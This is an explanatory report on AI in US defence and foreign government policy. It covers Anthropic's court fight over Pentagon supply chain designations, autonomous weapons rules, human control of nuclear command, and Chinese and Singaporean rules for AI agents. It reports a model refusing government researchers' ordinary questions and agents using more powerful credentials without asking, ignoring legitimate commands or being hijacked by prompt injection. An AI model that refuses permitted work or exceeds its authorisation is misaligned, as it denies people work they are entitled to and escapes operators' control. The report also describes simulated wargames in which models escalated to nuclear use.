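The government acted inconsistently toward Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael sent the company new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun to deploy it.

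### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in courts in California and Washington, D.C. The courts considered largely the same facts but had to apply different laws.

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process before punishing it, and exceeded the powers Congress had granted. The Pentagon's written case rested on a four-page memorandum, whose complaints included Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

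The technical evidence was also against the government. The memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed model, could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not shut the model down. Deployed models do not change by themselves, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

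On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" broadly, without requiring hostile intent. It found that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access or change the model afterward.

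Part of the majority's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government feared that a similar refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The researchers appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested malice.

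The two courts also interpreted another episode differently. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The California court described a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor about an operation, and found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. An appeals court that asks only whether an official's security judgement was reasonable can accept weaker evidence than a court that asks whether the official was punishing a critic.

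The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped procedures the law requires, but held that following them would not have changed the result. It also concluded that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term rather than for its public advocacy. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

These rulings depend on three ways a supplier might limit a customer. A supplier could remotely disable a deployed system, but the evidence in California ruled this out for Claude. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, which would affect an operation without any later intervention. Or it could prohibit a use in the contract and rely on the customer to comply. Anthropic's two limits were contractual in this sense, because it had no technical way to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit's concern about training is serious for a military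 planner, but it applies to some degree to every model trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Where the dispute stands

A permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and related agency actions, but the FASCSA designation still stands, so the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from their work on its contracts. A contractor that had to remove Claude from a missile-maintenance system could probably still use it in an unrelated commercial project. Mondaq notes that contractors have to remove Claude only once a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as an active requirement anyway.

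Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. It replied that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

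Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins.

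### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth's January order applies to every AI supplier, so "any lawful use" is the Pentagon's standard demand. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected human responsibility for the use of force and a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance. These resemble Anthropic's two limits, but if OpenAI's contract forbids only surveillance that is already unlawful, it satisfies the Pentagon's clause and adds little to existing law.

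In an internal message that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business. A safety layer can still matter if it blocks certain requests before they reach the model, but under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a refusal by such a layer could also be treated as a supply chain risk.

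In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's account does not describe the agreements' terms, so it does not show whether any of the companies kept limits beyond those required by law.

The June memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company has the *capability* to prevent a system's use, but it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Its wording fits a remote switch better than a promise in a contract. It is less clear whether the wording covers a trained refusal. If an agent declined to draft a list of targets, a commander might say the supplier had prevented its use, while the supplier could call the refusal a safety feature the government had accepted. Agencies will have to settle this in the policies they write under the memorandum or in their contracts.

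### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

The first argument for leaving the decision to elected government is accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law or refuse money, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. Officers planning an operation also need to know what an agent will do, and a military that bought from five suppliers could face five sets of restrictions, each of which might change with the supplier's management.

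Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The objection is strongest when a supplier can change its terms or its model during a conflict. It is weaker when both sides have written the limit into a contract, because the Pentagon can plan around a known limit or buy from someone else.

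The California case was about penalties that went much further than choosing another supplier, which nobody disputed the Pentagon was free to do. Someone can therefore believe that government should have the final word on lawful uses and still reject the ban on Anthropic's unrelated business.

The opposing argument is that a practice is sometimes "lawful" only because legislators have not yet considered it. American agencies can buy location data and other personal records from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand similar data from a phone company. For years, the labour needed to analyse these records gave people some practical protection. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to piece together one person's movements and contacts. Profiling a million people would then occupy 1,000 analysts for a year. If an agent needs one minute per person, 100 copies could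 finish in a week. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how agents could greatly expand surveillance without any change in the law.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for permission to file a brief supporting Anthropic's request for early relief in Washington (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict. That comparison leaves out the people an agent might watch, who were not parties to the case.

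Even so, suppliers are poorly placed to fill gaps in the law. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow its terms or on someone else to report a violation. A company can also drop its limits on use when a large contract is at stake, and the Pentagon can switch to a competitor that never had them. A statute would apply to every supplier and remain in force when a company changed its policy or a new president took office.

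The argument is stronger where the limit concerns what a product can do reliably. An aircraft manufacturer states the speed above which a wing may fail, and an air force would be unwise to treat this as interference in its operations. Anthropic's claim that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare was partly about reliability. The Pentagon could test the claim itself and might reach a different conclusion, but the developer usually knows more about how its model fails. The surveillance limit is different because the objection would remain even if an agent were very good at watching people.

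## Weapons and nuclear command

Anthropic would not supply Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon may build such weapons with other suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that U.S. policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, is binding on the department's own staff. Separate and much shorter commitments cover nuclear weapons.

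### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The glossary of *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A weapon meets this definition even if someone is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

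If an officer sends a drone to attack four particular tanks on a road, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. If the officer instead tells it to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific target group.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that shut down an enemy's power grid in a cyberattack without approval would therefore fall outside it. An agent that only recommends targets might too. Even if the directive applied, the weapons that agent supported could count as semi-autonomous, since the definition allows software to find and prioritise potential targets as long as an operator selects them. The directive sets no minimum time for approving each target. An officer who approved one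 every 30 seconds would approve 960 in an eight-hour shift.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of autonomous weapons to software. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and the program that assigns their targets may soon make the decision to kill. The proposed definition would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, this might include an agent that schedules fuel deliveries to an airbase. A test based on selecting targets would be easier to apply. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions, because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

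### What human judgment requires

The directive requires the military to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), another research institute, found that the 2023 revision left this wording unchanged.

According to a separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026), human judgment means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not mean manual control or a human in the loop. A commander could study the valley, conclude that only enemy forces are there and release the drone, which would then choose which tanks to attack.

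Other requirements support that decision. The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it, and train its operators. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Operators need a display they can easily understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

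The commander's judgment can be out of date by the time the weapon fires. Little may change in 20 minutes over empty sea, but a bus of refugees could enter a valley during a six-hour search. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so reviewers have to decide what is reasonable for each weapon.

### Which weapons need senior review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

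Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same limit on targets;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming equipment.

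A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would normally fall into the second group. The drone that hunts tanks would need senior review because it attacks instead of defending.

At the first review, the officials check whether the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and reduces the chance of failure. By the second review, the developers must have shown that trained operators can use the weapon lawfully and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly. Lawyers also examine the weapon at both reviews.

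A modified weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not quantify a substantial difference. Updates to a language model inside a weapon could often raise the question of whether a new review is needed, as updates do for medical devices.

In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the department's directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover early scientific research. If reviewers refuse to approve a weapon, the military may not develop or field it, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such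 weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The update due in September 2026

The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

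Other documents suggest the military expects to use more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unreleased targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

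A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official describes a stricter practice than the 2023 directive requires, so the Pentagon could change the practice without changing the directive. The statement does not contradict the doctrine, which is about the future.

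On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Some legislators want review requirements that a defense secretary could not withdraw. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate, which would require by law the review and verification of autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, but these do not bind the Pentagon unless they become law.

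### Who controls nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons than about conventional ones, but the promises cover different things.

The broadest American text was the nuclear rule in the Biden administration's 2024 framework, which kept a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the ..." to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch order to the information on which the president bases it. The June 2026 memorandum almost certainly withdrew this rule along with the rest of the framework.

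A narrower provision, in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, remains law. It states as United States policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons and checking that orders really come from those in command. The June memorandum could not repeal this provision. However, the provision is a statement of policy with no penalty, and it does not require a person to check the warnings and analysis that reach the president.

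At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting. The commitment is political, with no inspections or agreed definition of control, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons.

Britain and France went further in a paper that they and the United States submitted to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. The three governments promised to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. That promise is close to the later American framework. The change in American policy did not cancel the British and French commitments. Britain's defence ministry also said in 2022 that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all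 times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems.

None of these texts keeps AI out of nuclear command altogether. An AI system could still search satellite images for missile launchers, estimate where an incoming missile will land or compare possible responses. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI could help leaders decide faster but must never make the decision for them. But a system that selects the information leaders see can still influence their decision.

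A false alarm in 1983 shows why the steps before a decision to retaliate matter. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly reported a malfunction before any leader faced that decision.

### A chain of agents and one approval

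In a hypothetical case, a warning centre uses three AI agents. During a crisis, it receives 400 sensor reports in five minutes. The first agent discards 388 as noise and passes on 12. The second uses those 12 to rank three military responses, and the third drafts an order for the top-ranked one. An officer presents the draft order to the president, who has six minutes to approve or reject it.

The president makes the decision, and trained crews would have to carry it out by hand. Whether the commitments are met depends mostly on whether they cover the first two agents' work.

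| Commitment | What people must control | Met in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| US statute | Carrying out the president's decision | Yes, if the crews also verify the order |
| US and Chinese presidents, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, formally |
| British ministry, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders | Yes, formally, if a British prime minister made the decision |
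| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Doubtful |
| US framework, 2024 (withdrawn) | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Doubtful |

The centre's lawyers could argue that there is a human in the loop at every stage because an officer presents the result. This argument would be more convincing if the officer had time to examine the discarded reports. An officer who saw only the agents' summary would be passing on conclusions that nobody had checked.

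A calculation shows how much a filtering error could matter. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 before any alarm. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is no attack. After one alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 9%. A second alarm from an independent, equally accurate sensor raises it to about 91%.

Now suppose both reports came from the same satellite by different routes, but the first agent treated them as independent. The president would see a 91% chance of attack when the correct figure was 9%. Asking the other two agents to confirm the conclusion would not help, because they work from the same 12 reports.

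The president's approval is a real judgment only if the president could realistically have withheld it. For that, the president needs evidence from outside the chain of agents, some account of what the agents discarded, and an adviser who is free to disagree. The options should also include waiting, which may be missing if an agent has ranked only military responses. The research on automation bias described earlier gives little reason to expect a hurried person to notice what is missing.

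AI could also improve the decision. A well-tested program might spot the duplicate report sooner than a tired officer would, leaving more time for discussion. Developers would find it hard to establish whether it would do so in a real attack, because they have no data from a nuclear war and would have to rely on exercises and past false alarms.

### Language models in simulated crises

Tests of language models in invented crises are most relevant to the agent that ranks options. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

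The models' advice also depended on the country they were advising. They often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A government that replaced the model in its ranking agent might therefore change the advice without meaning to. However, the seven models tested are now old, and the test used separate written questions, so it did not measure how a model would act as a crisis developed.

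Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. The two did not have to match, so the model could bluff. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

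At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

Those results are a reason for caution about letting models act as leaders, but they do not measure the probability that AI would cause a nuclear war. If the 95% figure represents 20 of 21 games, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to almost 100%, even assuming the games were independent. The consequences were fictional, and the models may have treated the exercise as a game to win. Payne also tested the models as heads of state, a role the governments' commitments leave to people.

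Instructions can change how much a language model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter repeated an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes that users could make. Escalation fell substantially, and they concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their result weakens the claim that models are bound to escalate. It also means that whoever writes the instructions for an options agent can affect its advice to a leader, who may never see those instructions.

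### British policy and China's stated position

The British defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The American directive allows officials to consider such weapons case by case. The British policy does not rule out AI in weapons, but it holds people responsible however autonomous the weapon is.

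In November 2024 the ministry issued more detailed internal rules, Joint Service Publication 936, on making its AI dependable. They require the ministry's organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI ethics and to manage risks throughout a system's life. The rules are binding within defence, but Parliament has not made them law.

The main uncertainty is what "context-appropriate" involvement means. A House of Lords committee asked the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The government could therefore count a commander's advance decision to release the drone in the valley as enough human involvement, much as American officials could. The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, which goes well beyond the ministry's promise of human political control.

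China has supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons but describes them narrowly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, carries out its entire task without human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its own abilities. A drone that its operators could recall would probably fall outside this description.

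In 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Many supporters of a treaty want a similar division, but China defined the unacceptable group so narrowly that most plausible weapons would count as acceptable. China abstained when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023.

### The United Nations talks

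Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

A group of governmental experts has worked since 2024 on elements of a possible agreement. At its March 2026 session, several states wanted binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The experts later reached consensus on elements of an agreement but left open whether it should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

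That question went to a review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

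Countries at UN talks agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the parties replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts can recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but they do not have to.

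*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee in October to call for negotiations. Despite this wide support, a veto in Geneva can still block negotiations there.

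### A treaty or national review

Some supporters of a treaty would ban only certain autonomous weapons. The ICRC, for example, would prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. This approach would ban a drone that chose people to kill but could still allow a ship's missile defence.

One reason to prefer a treaty is that countries may hesitate to limit their own weapons unless their rivals do too. The UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them, according to A News. A country's review of its own weapons does little about a weapon another country has already built and sold. A treaty would also give outsiders a common rule for judging a government, whereas the Pentagon's reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon.

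Defenders of national review answer that the law of war already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whether or not a weapon is autonomous. Reviewers can examine a weapon's software, test results and intended use in more detail than a treaty could specify. They can also revise their requirements faster than 128 countries acting by consensus.

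CSIS adds the military argument that Russia is already using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from them. It wants American forces to experiment in training before a war leaves them no choice. This is a reason to test autonomous weapons, but it does not show which ones the military should be allowed to use.

How well national review protects civilians depends on whether the military carries it out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on four projects told the auditors that their projects' requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles. On three, officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after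 deployment.

The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The auditors' report suggests that the Pentagon may lack the staff to examine a growing number of weapons closely. It does not show that anyone violated Directive 3000.09, because the auditors looked at ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and the principles were guidance rather than orders.

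A treaty would be hard to enforce because the same drone might wait for an operator to choose a target or choose one itself, depending on a software setting that inspectors could not see from outside. Countries would probably have to rely on one another's testing records and national reviews, which armed forces usually keep secret.

Supporters could also leave the Geneva process and write a treaty without the countries that object. Campaigners and willing governments did this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

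## How China, Singapore and European governments draw the line

China, Singapore and the European Union have set their own limits on AI agents in government offices, banks and infrastructure. Their rules differ in which tasks and access they prohibit, which actions need a person's approval, and whether they are binding.

In 2026 China and Singapore both had to respond to OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes it as a personal assistant that users instruct through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The agent can research a topic across several websites, draft emails and pull data from a company's internal systems.

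### China's warnings about OpenClaw

Only press reports describe China's strictest measures. According to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices in March warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some of the unnamed sources said certain employees also could not install it on personal phones that used the company's network. Reuters, citing two sources, reported warnings to staff but no ban.

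The text of these notices does not appear to be public, so it is unclear who issued them, whether they allow exceptions and what happens to employees who ignore them. Later accounts are more certain than this evidence justifies. For example, Tom's Hardware headlined its article *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, but the article describes a warning. Managers at a state bank may still take an internal notice more seriously than published advice, because they answer to the government that sent it.

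The published documents are mostly technical advice. On 10 March, China's national cyber emergency centre issued an alert about OpenClaw's weak default settings, according to TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). It warned that an attacker could take over an agent with too many privileges, and that the agent might delete data by accident. Less than two weeks later, the centre and an industry association published recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet.

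The industry ministry's vulnerability platform gave the most detailed advice, a list of "six dos and six don'ts" covering four uses of OpenClaw. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted the list.

| Use | Main dangers | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Malicious plug-ins; an intruder spreading through the internal network | Separate network segment; no unapproved agents on the internal network; full logs |
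| Software development and IT operations | Hijacked machines; leaked passwords and network maps | Run in a virtual machine or sandbox; no administrator rights; human approval for important operations |
| Personal assistant | Deleted files; prompt injection; stolen keys | Access only to necessary folders; block dangerous commands or ask for a second confirmation |
| Financial trading | Wrong trades; account takeover; runaway orders | Human review; an emergency cut-off; a second confirmation for key operations |

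The platform does not rule out any of the four uses, even trading, which would be hard to fit within the Five Eyes agencies' limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The platform and the agencies give similar guidance on approval. The Chinese list asks for a second confirmation or human approval before an agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings, and the Five Eyes agencies give similar examples of high-impact actions. A second confirmation is a weaker safeguard if it comes from the same hurried user who gave the instruction.

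A state research centre went further on factories, warning in Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报* (2026) that OpenClaw on an operator's workstation might ignore legitimate commands and issue wrong ones, stopping a production line or damaging equipment. The centre counts more than 80 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. It says companies should not, "in principle", give OpenClaw system-level permissions, and that any exception needs a security assessment and approval. It also tells companies not to connect OpenClaw directly to an industrial control network, and lists no exceptions to that rule.

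Both documents use Chinese words for "prohibit", but the platform calls its list "recommendations" and the research centre puts its prohibitions under the heading "suggestions for handling". Like the Five Eyes guidance, both combine strong wording with weak legal force. But the research centre also refers companies to existing industrial security rules, so a company that ignored its advice might break one of those rules.

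The factory warning is about one product. In November, the Cyberspace Administration of China republished a Xinhua report praising a warehouse in Nanjing where the telecoms company ZTE uses several agents to decide which box goes to which production line and when. Automated shuttles, lifts and cranes follow the agents' instructions, moving goods among more than 100,000 storage positions. One agent rearranges the stock at night and has cut the distance travelled to collect items from over 400 kilometres a month to 160. The report shows that Chinese authorities accept agents that direct physical equipment, although a misplaced box is far less dangerous than a wrong command in a chemical plant.

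### China's national rules for agents

On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, state planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued implementation opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 uses that the three bodies want to promote, including energy, transport, finance and health care. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) adds the courts and online government services. Many of these uses would count as sensitive under the Five Eyes advice.

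The opinions make safety a "bottom-line" requirement and promise clear red lines. Adoption should proceed "from the easy to the difficult and step by step" (translation by the newsletter Sinocism). This is close to the Five Eyes advice to begin with low-risk tasks, but the Chinese authorities openly expect the difficult tasks to follow.

China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises the main limits in China's policy opinions on AI agents. The opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user has the final say, and an agent must not exceed its authorisation. For example, a designer might reserve the sale of a flat for the user, require the agent to get authorisation before paying a bill, and let it sort photographs alone.

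These categories do not specify how much approval a particular action needs. A bank could respect the customer's final say by asking before each transfer or by letting the customer cancel transfers afterwards. Cancelling works before a payment leaves the bank, but is little help once the money is in a thief's account.

Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* points out that the opinions are a policy document, but advises companies that the failures the opinions describe can still lead to liability under other laws. A company that gave an agent excessive permissions and leaked customers' data, for instance, could face penalties under data protection law. China's Personal Information Protection Law also lets people refuse a decision made solely by automated means if it has a major effect on their rights. The opinions support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and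 public security, which could make some of the policy binding.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has issued separate guidance for government offices. Its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) warn agencies against adopting models hastily and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. They do not recommend particular models or suppliers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, notes that the guidelines also encourage officials to explore agents for government work.

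### Agents on Chinese phones

China's clearest binding rule on agents applies to consumer devices. On 6 November the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. A manufacturer needs a network access licence for such devices, and the ministry has added agents to the tests for that licence. The Chinese technology site IThome lists the main requirements:

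- the manufacturer must test that the agent works properly with the device;
- it must also assess whether criminals could use the device for fraud;
- an agent may not force its way into an app whose developer has not agreed to the access;
- a manufacturer that wants to update the agent online must give the ministry a plan, and may offer the update to users only after an expert review.

Like least privilege, the consent rule bars a kind of access, but the app's developer decides whether to allow it, rather than the agent's operator. A bank could therefore keep every phone agent out of its app, even if a customer wanted to use one. The update rule resembles medical device regulation because officials examine the software before the public gets it. Neither rule requires the user to approve individual actions.

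Chinese officials still worry about agents acting without approval. According to Eastmoney's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a state institute's list of ten risks includes an agent that finds a more powerful login credential and uses it without asking the user. This leaves no record of approval and may result in deleted data. Xinhua reports that the ministry says its notice is meant to encourage innovation as well as security.

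China updated its AI safety governance framework in September. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo reports that the new version gives special attention to agents for the first time, including excessive permissions, malicious instructions and stolen credentials. In November, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other organisations signed a voluntary pact to monitor agents, stop them when they behave abnormally and leave users in final control of important matters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026).

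### Singapore sets limits by risk

Singapore does not bar agents from any class of task. In its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, IMDA asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make named people responsible, apply technical controls and teach users how to work with the agent. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

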